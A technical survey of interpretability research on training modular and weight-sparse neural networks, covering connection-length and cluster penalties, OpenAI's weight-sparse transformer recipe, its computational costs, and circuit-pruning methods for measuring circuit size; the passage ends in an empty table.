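*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea in neuroscience. It trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. The researchers placed 400 hidden neurons on a square grid and penalized the length of the connections between them. About 100 neurons stayed important after training, and the researchers grouped these by the tasks on which their activity varied most. Neurons from the same group were neighbours on the grid far more often than in 10,000 random rearrangements. In networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty, they were neighbours no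 more often than chance. However, recurrent networks trained on such tasks form functional groups even without a length penalty, so the penalty only placed each group's neurons near each other. Grouping neurons by activity also can't show whether each group works independently.

BIMT also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 in this experiment. The two methods were about equal when the neurons were in a line instead of a grid, or when the network was trained on a harder set of 84 tasks.

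*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* has the strongest evidence that modules formed this way can have separate functions. The researchers used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to train an agent to move through small grids. Its task was either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in two or three dimensions, or to go to the correct one of two keys. They changed the penalty on each weight to roughly log(1 + d·|w|), where d is the connection's length and w is its weight. L1 penalises two weights of size 1 as much as one of size 2. At a length of 1, the logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight, so it favours fewer connections. After training, they deleted every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer and trained the network further without the penalty.

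The resulting networks had a module for each direction of movement. To find these automatically, the researchers ran the Louvain algorithm without the input neurons, then attached each input to the module it was most strongly connected to. They merged neighbouring modules as long as this improved a score, which was higher when modules had little outside connection and matched groups of neurons with correlated activity. To test a module's function, they set all its parameters to −50, effectively disabling it. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. In the obstacle tasks the agent succeeded less often, but the share of its moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the other modules still seemed to work.

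Movement along separate axes is an unusually easy problem to divide, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. At the strength where modules first appeared, the penalty also reduced the agents' average success by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty. Training took 17% longer, mostly because of the penalty rather than the swaps.

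### Penalising connections between clusters

Filan and colleagues designed a penalty that lowers the n-cut without deciding in advance which neurons belong together. It uses the eigenvalues of the matrix used in spectral clustering. If the k-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the network's graph divides easily into k parts. In the four-neuron example from the previous section, the second eigenvalue is 0.5. If the two weights that connect the clusters shrink from 1 to 0.1, this eigenvalue falls to about 0.06. The eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them during training.

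The researchers tested this on small MLPs trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, penalising the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The average n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93 without reducing accuracy. However, shuffled copies of the penalised networks scored even lower, at 8.14, so the penalty had not made the networks more modular than chance. The penalty worked better when combined with pruning. It lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, below the shuffled copies' 6.31, and seven of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten without the penalty. But accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

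A method that takes less compute worked better on MLPs. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size the same, then trained as usual. After pruning, networks trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary pruned networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method did little for convolutional networks, where no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. Because the tags were random, the low n-cut doesn't show what the clusters do.

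Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a revised and retitled version of their earlier paper, assign the clusters in advance. They cut each layer into four equal blocks of neurons and minimise

loss = prediction loss − λ · C

where C is their score from the previous section, the share of squared weight inside clusters, with the blocks as the clusters. The paper writes this term with both a plus and a minus sign, but only the minus sign rewards modularity. Their blocks ignore what the neurons do. Grouping neurons by how their weights changed during training gave a slightly higher C at the start, but the advantage disappeared once they trained with the penalty.

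The researchers tested whether a block was sufficient for a task by switching off all the others, and whether it was necessary by switching off that block alone. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. The earlier version of the paper attributed such results to the penalty, but blocks in an ordinary CNN also specialised in particular classes.

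To find the circuit for each class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the CNN one by one until only those needed for that class remained. On average, these circuits had 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. By their count, the penalty acted on fewer than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing those weights alone can't explain the difference. Their search was too slow for larger models, and they showed this result only for small image classifiers.

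### What happens in language models

Liu and colleagues left language models to future work, and none of the later BIMT tests described above used one. The available evidence on language models comes from Golechha and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text and a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on chemistry questions. They applied the cluster penalty to the MLP weights during fine-tuning.

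The score is easy to raise. With four clusters, Pythia's rose from 0.24, about what a random division gives, to 0.97 after two passes through the data. But the score uses squared weights, which makes the clusters look more separate than they are. Three quarters of the weights run between clusters and hold the remaining 3% of the squared weight, so a typical one is about a ninth the size of a weight inside a cluster. If the weights in each group are roughly equal in size, those between clusters still hold about a quarter of the total absolute weight, which is what the n-cut measures.

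The clusters did not develop clear functions. In Gemma, hardly any cluster specialised in a type of chemistry question, with or without the penalty, and the modular model performed worse. In GPT-2, with only one cluster switched on in layer 5, the modular model got about 80% of the test predictions wrong, far more than the ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues also counted how many clusters could handle each prediction alone. In the main text they conclude that the modular model usually had one or two such clusters, but in the appendix they interpret the same chart as showing that it often had three. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the clusters divided up the work.

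Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for modules at the wrong level of detail. Another possible reason is that they penalised each weight matrix separately. The clusters in one layer need not match those in the next, and the residual stream mixes information from all the clusters. A module spanning several layers would need matching clusters throughout the model, including in attention, and they did not train a language model this way.

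### How failure shows

Unlike the methods in the next section, a length cost or a cluster penalty doesn't set weights to exactly zero, so the trained network can look sparse in a diagram and still be dense. Liu and colleagues draw each weight as a line with thickness proportional to the weight's size, which makes the smallest weights too thin to see. Deleting the small weights and measuring the loss again shows whether the network's performance depends on them.

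A module may also be specific to a single training run. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights of the modular addition network, the connections from its second layer to its outputs were quite different after training, although the modules stayed mostly in the same places. Other random starts gave different sets of modules. A claim about how networks solve a task therefore needs evidence from several runs.

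Modules that share work are harder to spot, because they can look separate in most of the network. In the reinforcement learning experiments, both modules in the key task used the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty was. The agent needs that input to solve the task, so this sharing is not a flaw. In a more weakly penalised network for the same task, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%, so much of that behaviour must have come from elsewhere. An agent trained on the video game Pong formed only one module, which is reasonable because the paddle moves along a single axis. Its wiring also revealed a weakness, which was that the agent relied on the position of its opponent, and in training the opponent always followed the ball. After the researchers removed that input and retrained the agent,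 it performed only slightly worse.

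## Training a transformer with most of its weights at zero

A length penalty or a cluster penalty shrinks weights but doesn't set how many connections the finished network will use. Gao and colleagues choose that number in advance. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Their sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. They published the method in November 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and other researchers have since copied it. Its main drawback is that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability.

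### The model and its training text

The design is close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and they read at most 256 tokens at a time. The limit on nonzero values applies to the biases as well as the weights, including the weights of the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vectors into predictions.

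The training text is all Python code, generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple part. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple text would make circuits easier to see in a small model, but they didn't test this.

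The recipe also works on ordinary English. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, followed it almost exactly to train models on short stories. Like the original work, it found smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, though the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks.

### One training step

Training repeatedly computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the prediction error. The optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, called moments. One (m) averages the recent gradients and the other (v) averages their squares. Leaving out a small correction for early steps, it changes each weight w by

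new w = w − learning rate × (m / (√v + ε) + 0.1 × w)

where the last term pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient for every weight, including those at zero.
2. Update every weight with AdamW.
3. Find the fraction of weights allowed at this point in training.
4. In each matrix, keep that fraction of the weights, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the others to zero. Leave every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights.

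Suppose a matrix is limited to three nonzero weights and has the weights 0.50, −0.30, 0.08, 0, 0 and 0. An AdamW step changes them to 0.49, −0.31, 0.05, 0.06, −0.01 and 0.02. The three largest in magnitude are now 0.49, −0.31 and 0.06, so the fourth weight stays and the third is set to zero, along with the last two.

The fourth weight could return only because the optimiser received a gradient for it while it was zero. Gao and colleagues keep the gradients and both moments dense for this reason. A zeroed weight starts each step from zero, so to return it must exceed the smallest surviving weight in magnitude after a single update. Its moments carry over between steps, however, so gradients that keep pushing it in the same direction accumulate in them.

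The constant ε affects which weights return. Most versions of Adam set it to about 0.00000001, whereas Gao and colleagues use 0.1. If two zeroed weights have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001, m is about the same size as √v for both. With the tiny ε, both weights therefore move by about one full learning rate, although one gradient is 100 times the other. With ε at 0.1, the first weight moves about 91 times as far as the second. When gradients are small compared with 0.1, the larger ε favours the weights that would reduce the error most.

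### Tightening the limit during training

Training starts with a dense model. The fraction of weights allowed to be nonzero then falls linearly and reaches its target halfway through training, or 80% of the way through for the largest and sparsest models. If the target is 1 in 1,000 and is reached halfway through, half the weights are still nonzero after 25% of training and 10% after 45%. The next 5% of training sets 99 out of every 100 remaining weights to zero.

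Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate as they set more weights to zero, because they found that sparser models need larger steps. They multiply an ordinary schedule, which rises briefly and then declines, by 1/√L0. L0 falls a hundredfold in that last stretch, so this factor grows tenfold. Tightening the limit gradually brought no benefit without this change.

They report that gradual tightening helps substantially, but also that schedules that tighten within the first few training steps reached a similar final error. It is therefore unclear how much of the long dense phase is necessary, which matters for the cost of training.

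### How many connections remain

The table shows the average number of nonzero weights per neuron and per attention head at different levels of sparsity. The heads have 16 channels each for queries, keys, values and outputs, as in most of Gao and colleagues' models.

| Residual channels | Weights kept | Reading weights per neuron | Weights per attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | All | 2,048 | 131,072 |
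| 2,048 | 1 in 4 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 2,048 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 131 |

The settings in the 1-in-64 row are from *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, a small published model with two layers, trained with this recipe on 3 billion tokens of stories. A person can look through 16 inputs to a neuron, but not 512. Researchers call models weight-sparse even when their numbers of connections differ greatly. For example, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same top-k rule but does much of its analysis on models that keep 1 weight in 4.

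These are averages, and some neurons keep many more weights than others because the selection ranks all the weights in a matrix together. If the minimum of four applies to each matrix separately, it conflicts with the sparsest setting. Four weights out of 2,048 is 1 in 512, so a model that keeps 1 in 1,000 would need at least 4,000 channels or a lower minimum.

Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights (L0) reduces the connections per neuron. For example, a model with 2,048 channels that keeps 1 weight in 250 has about 8 reading weights per neuron. Doubling both the channels and the neurons quadruples the possible connections, so at the same L0 the wider model keeps 1 weight in 1,000, or about 4 reading weights per neuron. Gao and colleagues found that widening at a fixed L0 improved prediction and made circuits smaller, since the larger model can do everything the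 smaller one can and has more possible positions for its nonzero weights.

### Choices that make the model easier to read

Gao and colleagues tested many of their settings by changing one at a time, and searched for the best learning rate in every experiment. They ran the experiments at different points in the project with slightly different settings, so the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

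Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of all the channels. If four channels hold 4, 0, 0 and 0, LayerNorm turns them into about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, so the three zero channels become nonzero. RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which is 2 here, and gives 2, 0, 0 and 0. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm so that channels at zero stay at zero. They can also merge its scaling factors into the weights that follow without making any zero weights nonzero.

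All the channels in an attention head share one attention pattern, so a large head is likely to combine several functions. Heads with only 16 channels seemed to have clearer meanings, though this was not measured, and small heads run more slowly. For some models, Gao and colleagues also added an attention sink, which is a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax. The softmax normally forces a head to divide all its attention among the tokens, but the sink lets it attend to almost nothing. This gave cleaner attention circuits and had little effect on the prediction error.

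The models also have one dense component, a table with a score for every pair of adjacent tokens. The model looks up the latest token and adds the scores in its row to the predictions. These scores are easy to interpret, and without them the sparse weights would have to store which tokens often follow which. The table improved prediction, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has about 4.2 million entries. An 8-layer model that keeps 1 weight in 1,000 has only about 0.4 million nonzero weights elsewhere, if its MLP blocks are four times as wide as the residual stream, as in GPT-2. A comparison of models by L0 should therefore state whether it counts the table.

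Most of the models have no explicit information about token positions, and leaving it out made little difference to the error. Some earlier models stored positions in extra channels that the layers could read but not change. This made the models easier to interpret because fewer attention channels were active at once.

The limit on activations keeps the largest quarter by absolute value. It applies to what each block reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself. A mild limit helped, but a tight one hurt, as a later section explains.

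### Penalising the number of weights instead

Researchers can penalize the number of nonzero weights (L0) instead of fixing it. L0 changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. In 2018, Louizos and colleagues got around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is nonzero, and the penalty is proportional to the expected number of nonzero gates, which changes smoothly.

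Gao and colleagues compared a modified version of this method with theirs on a small language-modelling task. A strong penalty often closed every gate, which stopped the model from learning, so they switched the penalty off when the number of nonzero weights fell below a minimum. They also started the gates at random values, with a set share already closed. The penalty still gave slightly higher error than top-k selection at every level of sparsity. They note that an earlier comparison on machine translation had a similar result. Top-k selection also sets L0 exactly, whereas a penalty has to be tuned to reach the intended L0.

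### Why the models cost so much

The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the computation applies to both training and running a weight-sparse model. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls this a "terrible cost" and says having to train new models is a downside of the approach.

Most of the computation in training a sparse transformer is multiplication by zero. The designer of the story model with 1,024 channels paired it with a dense model that, judging by its name, has 128 channels. A square matrix in the dense model has 128 × 128, or 16,384, weights. The matching matrix in the sparse model has the same number of nonzero weights, scattered over about a million positions. A graphics processor (GPU) that multiplies the whole sparse matrix does 64 times as much work for the same number of working connections.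 If only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, the GPU performs 1,000 multiplications for each one that uses a nonzero weight.

Skipping the zeros is hard to do quickly because GPUs get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply large rectangular tiles of numbers stored next to each other in memory. Scattered nonzero weights don't fill such tiles. The GPU's general-purpose cores can handle them individually, but on Nvidia's H100 chip these cores perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Even with no overhead, skipping zeros on the general-purpose cores would be faster only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster in practice below 1%.

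Tensor cores support one sparse pattern, called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This pattern can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues gained less. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), which uses the pattern to speed up ordinary pretraining, notes that scattered zeros are difficult to fit into it. Special chips wouldn't fully solve the problem either, according to Gao and colleagues. A chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs room for the extra wiring, so it can't fit as many arithmetic units as a chip built for dense matrices.

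Each training step needs three multiplications per weight matrix, to compute the outputs, pass the error back to the inputs, and find the gradient of the weights. Sparse weights reduce the work in only the first two. The third multiplies the inputs by the errors, both of which are largely dense, and the top-k rule needs the gradient for every weight, including those at zero. Even if the first two multiplications took no time, a step would be at most three times as fast. The optimizer's two moments also take up as much memory as in a dense model. Gao and colleagues tried storing only the most important moments, but this always made training noticeably worse.

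The long tightening phase also limits how much computation can be saved. When the allowed fraction of nonzero weights falls to almost zero over the first half of training, about a quarter of the weights are nonzero, averaged over the run. Skipping every zero would then reduce the computation by a factor of about four at most. Many neurons also stop contributing during training but still use computation.

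Selecting the weights to keep is also surprisingly slow, because standard software sorts all of them to find the largest. Gao and colleagues sped this up by searching for the cutoff value, repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

Size remains a problem even for a laboratory that has enough computing power. Gao and colleagues say that it "remains a challenge" to scale past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable.

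### What faster software changes

In 2026, several research groups published kernels for sparse models. Kernels are programs that run on a GPU's cores. In *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) built a network layer called SNACK that stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, and tested it in the smallest version of GPT-2 on a consumer graphics card. The masked models in the table store full matrices and multiply the unwanted weights by zero. Perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better.

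| Model | Zeros in the MLP weights | Perplexity | Peak memory (MB) | Training time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 29.7 | 2,032 | 39.9 |
| Masked | 90% | 77.6 | 2,261 | 41.7 |
| SNACK | 90% | 77.3 | 1,498 | 127.2 |
| Masked | 99% | 131.9 | 2,261 | 41.8 |
| SNACK | 99% | 130.3 | 1,366 | 70.7 |

At 99% zeros, SNACK used about 40% less memory than the masked model but took 69% longer. Much of the extra time goes to starting the kernel and converting data, a fixed overhead that matters less as the zeros increase. In a test of one large layer with 99% zeros, SNACK was almost eight times as fast as dense multiplication. Badour and colleagues replaced only the MLP weights in GPT-2 and left the rest of the model dense.

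SNACK saves memory by computing gradients only for weights that are already nonzero. This rules out Gao and colleagues' selection rule, because a weight at zero never gets the gradient that could make it nonzero. A possible compromise is to choose new connections only occasionally. RigL, an earlier method, does this by removing small weights and adding connections where the gradient is large. Badour and colleagues found that RigL with SNACK matched ordinary RigL's accuracy to within 0.2% on an image classifier. Gao and colleagues suggest spreading their selection over many steps in a similar way, but they have not shown that this preserves the quality of their models.

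Other new kernels solve different problems. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, speed up models whose neurons are mostly inactive but whose weights are dense. Training ran 21.9% faster for a model with 2 billion parameters and 1.5% slower for one with 0.5 billion. In the larger model, only 24 neurons per layer were active on an average token, far fewer than the one in four that Gao and colleagues allow. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) speeds up finished models with moderately sparse weights, so it doesn't speed up training.

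Better engineering also speeds up the original recipe. The replication on short stories reports training about three times as fast as OpenAI's code, and its code adds support for multiple GPUs. The speedup is useful but small compared with a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times. Researchers who only want to study a weight-sparse model don't need to train one, because OpenAI has released the weights of all the sparse models in the paper. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* packages one of them to run by itself.

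### How training goes wrong

Some failures are visible in the prediction error, while others appear only when someone inspects the weights or extracts circuits.

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Very large gradients | Training becomes unstable | Scale down any gradient whose root mean square exceeds 1 |
| Learning rate starts too high | Training is unstable at high learning rates, and the best achievable error is worse | Raise the rate gradually over the first 1% of training or slightly longer |
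| Learning rate ignores L0 | Gradual tightening brings no benefit | Multiply the rate by 1/√L0 |
| Limit tightens too early | The largest, sparsest models do worse | Tighten over 80% of training |
| Fast approximate selection favours certain matrix rows | Training gets worse, and the surviving weights form an artificial pattern | Change how the method groups weights, and select exactly in the final steps |
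| Training runs too long | Prediction improves while the circuits for individual tasks grow | Measure circuit size as well as prediction error |

A neuron is dead if it outputs nothing on any text. The gradient for a neuron's reading weights depends on its writing weights, and the gradient for its writing weights depends on its activation. If selection removes all of a neuron's weights and its bias, its activation and all its gradients are zero, so dense gradients can't revive it. The limit on activations can have a similar effect on a neuron that never ranks in the top quarter.

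Researchers can identify dead neurons by checking which ones are never active over a large sample of text. Requiring at least four nonzero weights per neuron reduces the number of dead neurons, but it makes prediction worse and its effect on interpretability is unclear. Gao and colleagues are not sure they would use this minimum again. They suspect that it keeps some useless neurons alive, which would make a random sample of neurons look harder to interpret than it should. They would prefer a better way to restart dead neurons.

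A mistake in the schedule may also not show up in the prediction error. Gao and colleagues discovered that their code was tightening the sparsity limits on the embedding, unembedding and biases in a few steps in the middle of training, instead of gradually. Correcting this seemed to make both prediction and interpretability very slightly worse, so they left the mistake in. Recording the number of nonzero weights in each matrix would have revealed it.

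## Finding the smallest circuit that performs a task

A model with few nonzero weights could still use most of them for each behaviour, so Gao and colleagues measure interpretability separately from sparsity. They write a set of simple tasks, search the trained model for the smallest part that can still do each one, and count the connections in that part. This search, called circuit pruning, chooses which nodes to keep without changing the weights.

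### The tasks

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quote, depending on how the string began. In another, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model continues a later line with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. In a third, a program opens a file, and the model has to infer from the file's name whether the program will read it or write to it.

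The prompts come in pairs with opposite answers. In the quote task, the two prompts differ only in the opening quote. Gao and colleagues also made sure that the text that determines the answer is a single token. The quote task puts an opening bracket before the quote because the two together are always one token, whereas a quote alone can end up in many different tokens.

The task loss is the average prediction error on these prompts. Guessing between two equally likely answers gives a loss of about 0.69. Gao and colleagues usually require a circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

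### Counting nodes and edges

A circuit's size is its number of edges, so the smallest possible MLP circuit has size 2. If five neurons in a dense model all read the same ten channels and all write to the same ten others, the circuit has 25 nodes and 100 edges. If each neuron keeps only two reading weights and two writing weights, the circuit has the same 25 nodes but only 20 edges.

Gao and colleagues report the geometric mean of the circuit sizes over the 20 tasks, which is the 20th root of their product. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 370. The geometric mean keeps one large circuit from dominating the score, since halving any circuit lowers it by the same proportion. But the score can also be low when the model has a very large circuit for one task.

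### How the search works

The search gives each node an on/off switch, called a mask. A model with 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels has about 180,000 masks, assuming 128 attention heads per layer and MLP blocks four times as wide as the residual stream. Each mask applies to all tokens and all prompts, so the search produces one circuit for the whole task.

Switching a node off replaces its activation with its average over the pretraining text:

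node's output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × average activation

A node left out of the circuit is fixed at its average activation over all the training text, so it still passes on a constant but no longer carries information about the prompt. Averaging over only the task's prompts would make the test easier to pass. For example, every prompt in the quote task is inside a string, so a node that is active only inside strings would be fixed at a high value. The rest of the model would then still receive the information that the prompt is inside a string. The node's average over all the training text is much lower, so the circuit has to include the node if it needs that information.

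Each mask depends on a learned number between −1 and 1, and is 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise. This step function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient can't be used to adjust the number. The search therefore computes gradients as if the step were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. This surrogate gradient is an approximation, but it lets a node that is off switch back on if that would help.

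The search minimises

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c is the price of keeping a node. At the suggested starting value of 0.0001, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than 0.0001. Nearly all nodes start switched on. Keeping all 180,000 would add 18 to the objective, so there is strong pressure at first to remove them. Each step uses 64 pairs of prompts.

The number of nodes left after training may not give a task loss of exactly 0.15, so the algorithm searches for the number that does by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 180,000 nodes, this takes at most 18 rounds. Gao and colleagues found that the result sometimes differs substantially from the number left after training.

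Removing most of a model often leaves its predictions too confident or not confident enough. Gao and colleagues correct this by fitting a multiplier and an offset for the final logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If a circuit always scores the correct answer 0.5 higher than the wrong one, its loss is 0.47, well above the target. Multiplying the scores by four raises the gap to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target. The correction lets a circuit pass if it consistently scores the correct answer higher, even if only slightly. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

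### Tuning the search

The search has eight settings of its own, which are hard to choose by hand. Gao and colleagues start from the values in the table.

| Setting | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Price of keeping a node (c) | 0.0001 |
| Average initial value of the numbers behind the masks | 0.1 |
| Random spread of those initial values | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.003 |
| Share of the run spent raising the learning rate | 0.05 |
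| Weight decay, which pulls the numbers towards zero | 0.001 |
| 1 − β₂, which sets how fast the optimiser forgets old gradients | 0.05 |
| Temperature, which sets the width of the S-shaped curve | 1 |

The paper describes a search in which the learning rate only falls, which contradicts the fifth row. Anyone reimplementing the method should test both versions.

An automatic tuner called CARBS then adjusts the search settings separately for each combination of model and task. In each of 32 rounds, it runs the search with eight sets of values and uses the results to choose the next eight. That makes 256 searches per task, or 5,120 to score one model on all 20 tasks. The first results are generally poor and improve dramatically by the end. Because a badly tuned search makes a model look harder to interpret than it is, two models can be compared fairly only if both get the same amount of tuning.

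The published circuits come from several search procedures. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, one set of searches used 768 tuning runs per task and another used 256 runs with rescaled logits. Two older sets used earlier algorithms, one of which fixed the number of nodes instead of the target loss. Researchers who reuse these circuits should compare sizes only within one set.

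### Why the result is only the smallest circuit found

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between a circuit from which no single part can be removed and the smallest possible circuit. A circuit can meet the first condition even when a completely different, smaller one performs the same task. Gao and colleagues' search guarantees neither, and they had to remove some useless nodes by hand before studying circuits in detail.

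Proving that a circuit is the smallest possible is rarely feasible. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that a circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets to test, while one with 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰. The paper explains that size therefore matters for interpretability, because researchers can check a small circuit in ways that are impossible for a large one.

At every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried, learned masks found circuits with far fewer edges than attribution did. Attribution is a simpler method that uses gradients to estimate how much each node affects the task loss, then keeps the nodes with the largest effects. One likely reason for the gap is that attribution estimates each node's importance while the rest of the model is intact, and a node's effect can change once most of the others are removed. Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates from the previous section as masks,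 but these did no better than their own method.

The search removes nodes because this is computationally simpler than removing edges. Removing edges would be better, since removing only nodes can leave a useless connection between two useful nodes. The search also treats a head's query and key channels as separate nodes, although they usually work in pairs. Gao and colleagues would now give each pair one mask.

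### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a dense and a weight-sparse model with about the same pretraining loss. On average across tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. This ratio was roughly the same at each of the many target losses they tried. Both models could reach very low task losses with large enough circuits.

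Some of this difference could come from how circuit size is counted. In the earlier example, the sparse circuit had a fifth as many edges as the dense one but no fewer nodes. Zhang found this problem in pruned vision transformers. Their circuits had far fewer weights than the dense model's circuits, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights overall. As a share of the model's weights, the pruned models' circuits were at least as large as the dense model's.

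The replication on short stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, avoided this problem by counting nodes. Its sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks about matching pronouns to names, but only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits on the third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies by task.

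In the replication, circuit size also depended on how nodes were removed. Setting removed nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. For the simplest pronoun task, the circuits had about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages, so circuit sizes are not comparable between studies that remove nodes differently.

A circuit that can do a task alone may not be what the full model relies on, because the model may have other ways to do it. To test this, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, although the circuit was a tiny fraction of the model. Removing larger circuits did slightly more damage.

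Other weight-sparse models don't always pass this removal test. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on web text. They tested it on four tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. On IOI and a task about Python documentation, removing the circuit barely lowered the score or even raised it. However, about a third of this model's weights were nonzero, it had no limit on activations, and Yan and colleagues chose its circuits by attribution. The result is therefore weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' models, but it shows that researchers need to repeat the removal test for each new model.

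### The trade-off between capability and circuit size

Gao and colleagues plot each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size, so the best models are at the bottom left. The models have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and their circuits average roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The models that no other model beats on both measures form a curve called the capability-interpretability frontier.

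Cutting the number of nonzero weights makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

Part of the reason is that the positions of the nonzero weights also store information. Suppose a model has 3.7 million nonzero weights among 119 million positions. Doubling its width gives about 475 million positions, so specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes two more bits. Training can use these 7.4 million extra bits to choose a better arrangement of connections, even though the number of connections stays the same.

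A more capable model needs more nonzero weights, which makes its circuits larger. Widening the model can offset this, but training then takes more compute because GPUs also process the zero weights.

According to Barez and colleagues, keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights was still a challenge in November 2026. By comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They expect that, even if the method scales, such a model's circuits for complex behaviours would be extremely large, and that researchers might need automated tools to understand them.

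### What circuit size leaves out

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. Its nodes may respond to several unrelated concepts, or it may contain a calculation that no one can describe in words. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Optimising for size alone is also unsafe, because the search can find small circuits that misrepresent how the full model works, as happened in the replication.

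Circuit size also doesn't measure how much a person has to explain about each node. A full explanation has to cover when a node is on and, if its strength matters, its strength as well. To test how much strength mattered, Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values, a low one and a high one. This raised the average task loss from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model. The results were noisy, but the loss generally rose less in models with more nonzero weights. By this measure, reducing the number of nonzero weights made models harder to interpret, although it made them easier to interpret by circuit size.

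The choice of target can also change which model seems more interpretable. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared two versions of the smallest GPT-2, one given ordinary further training and the other given adversarial training, which makes a model resist small disturbances to its inputs. Both performed IOI almost perfectly. Elimadi measured how much of this behaviour a circuit recovered, from 0% for a model run entirely on activations from prompts with the names swapped to 100% for the full model. The table gives the number of edges needed, where an edge joins whole attention heads or MLP blocks.

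| Behaviour recovered | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
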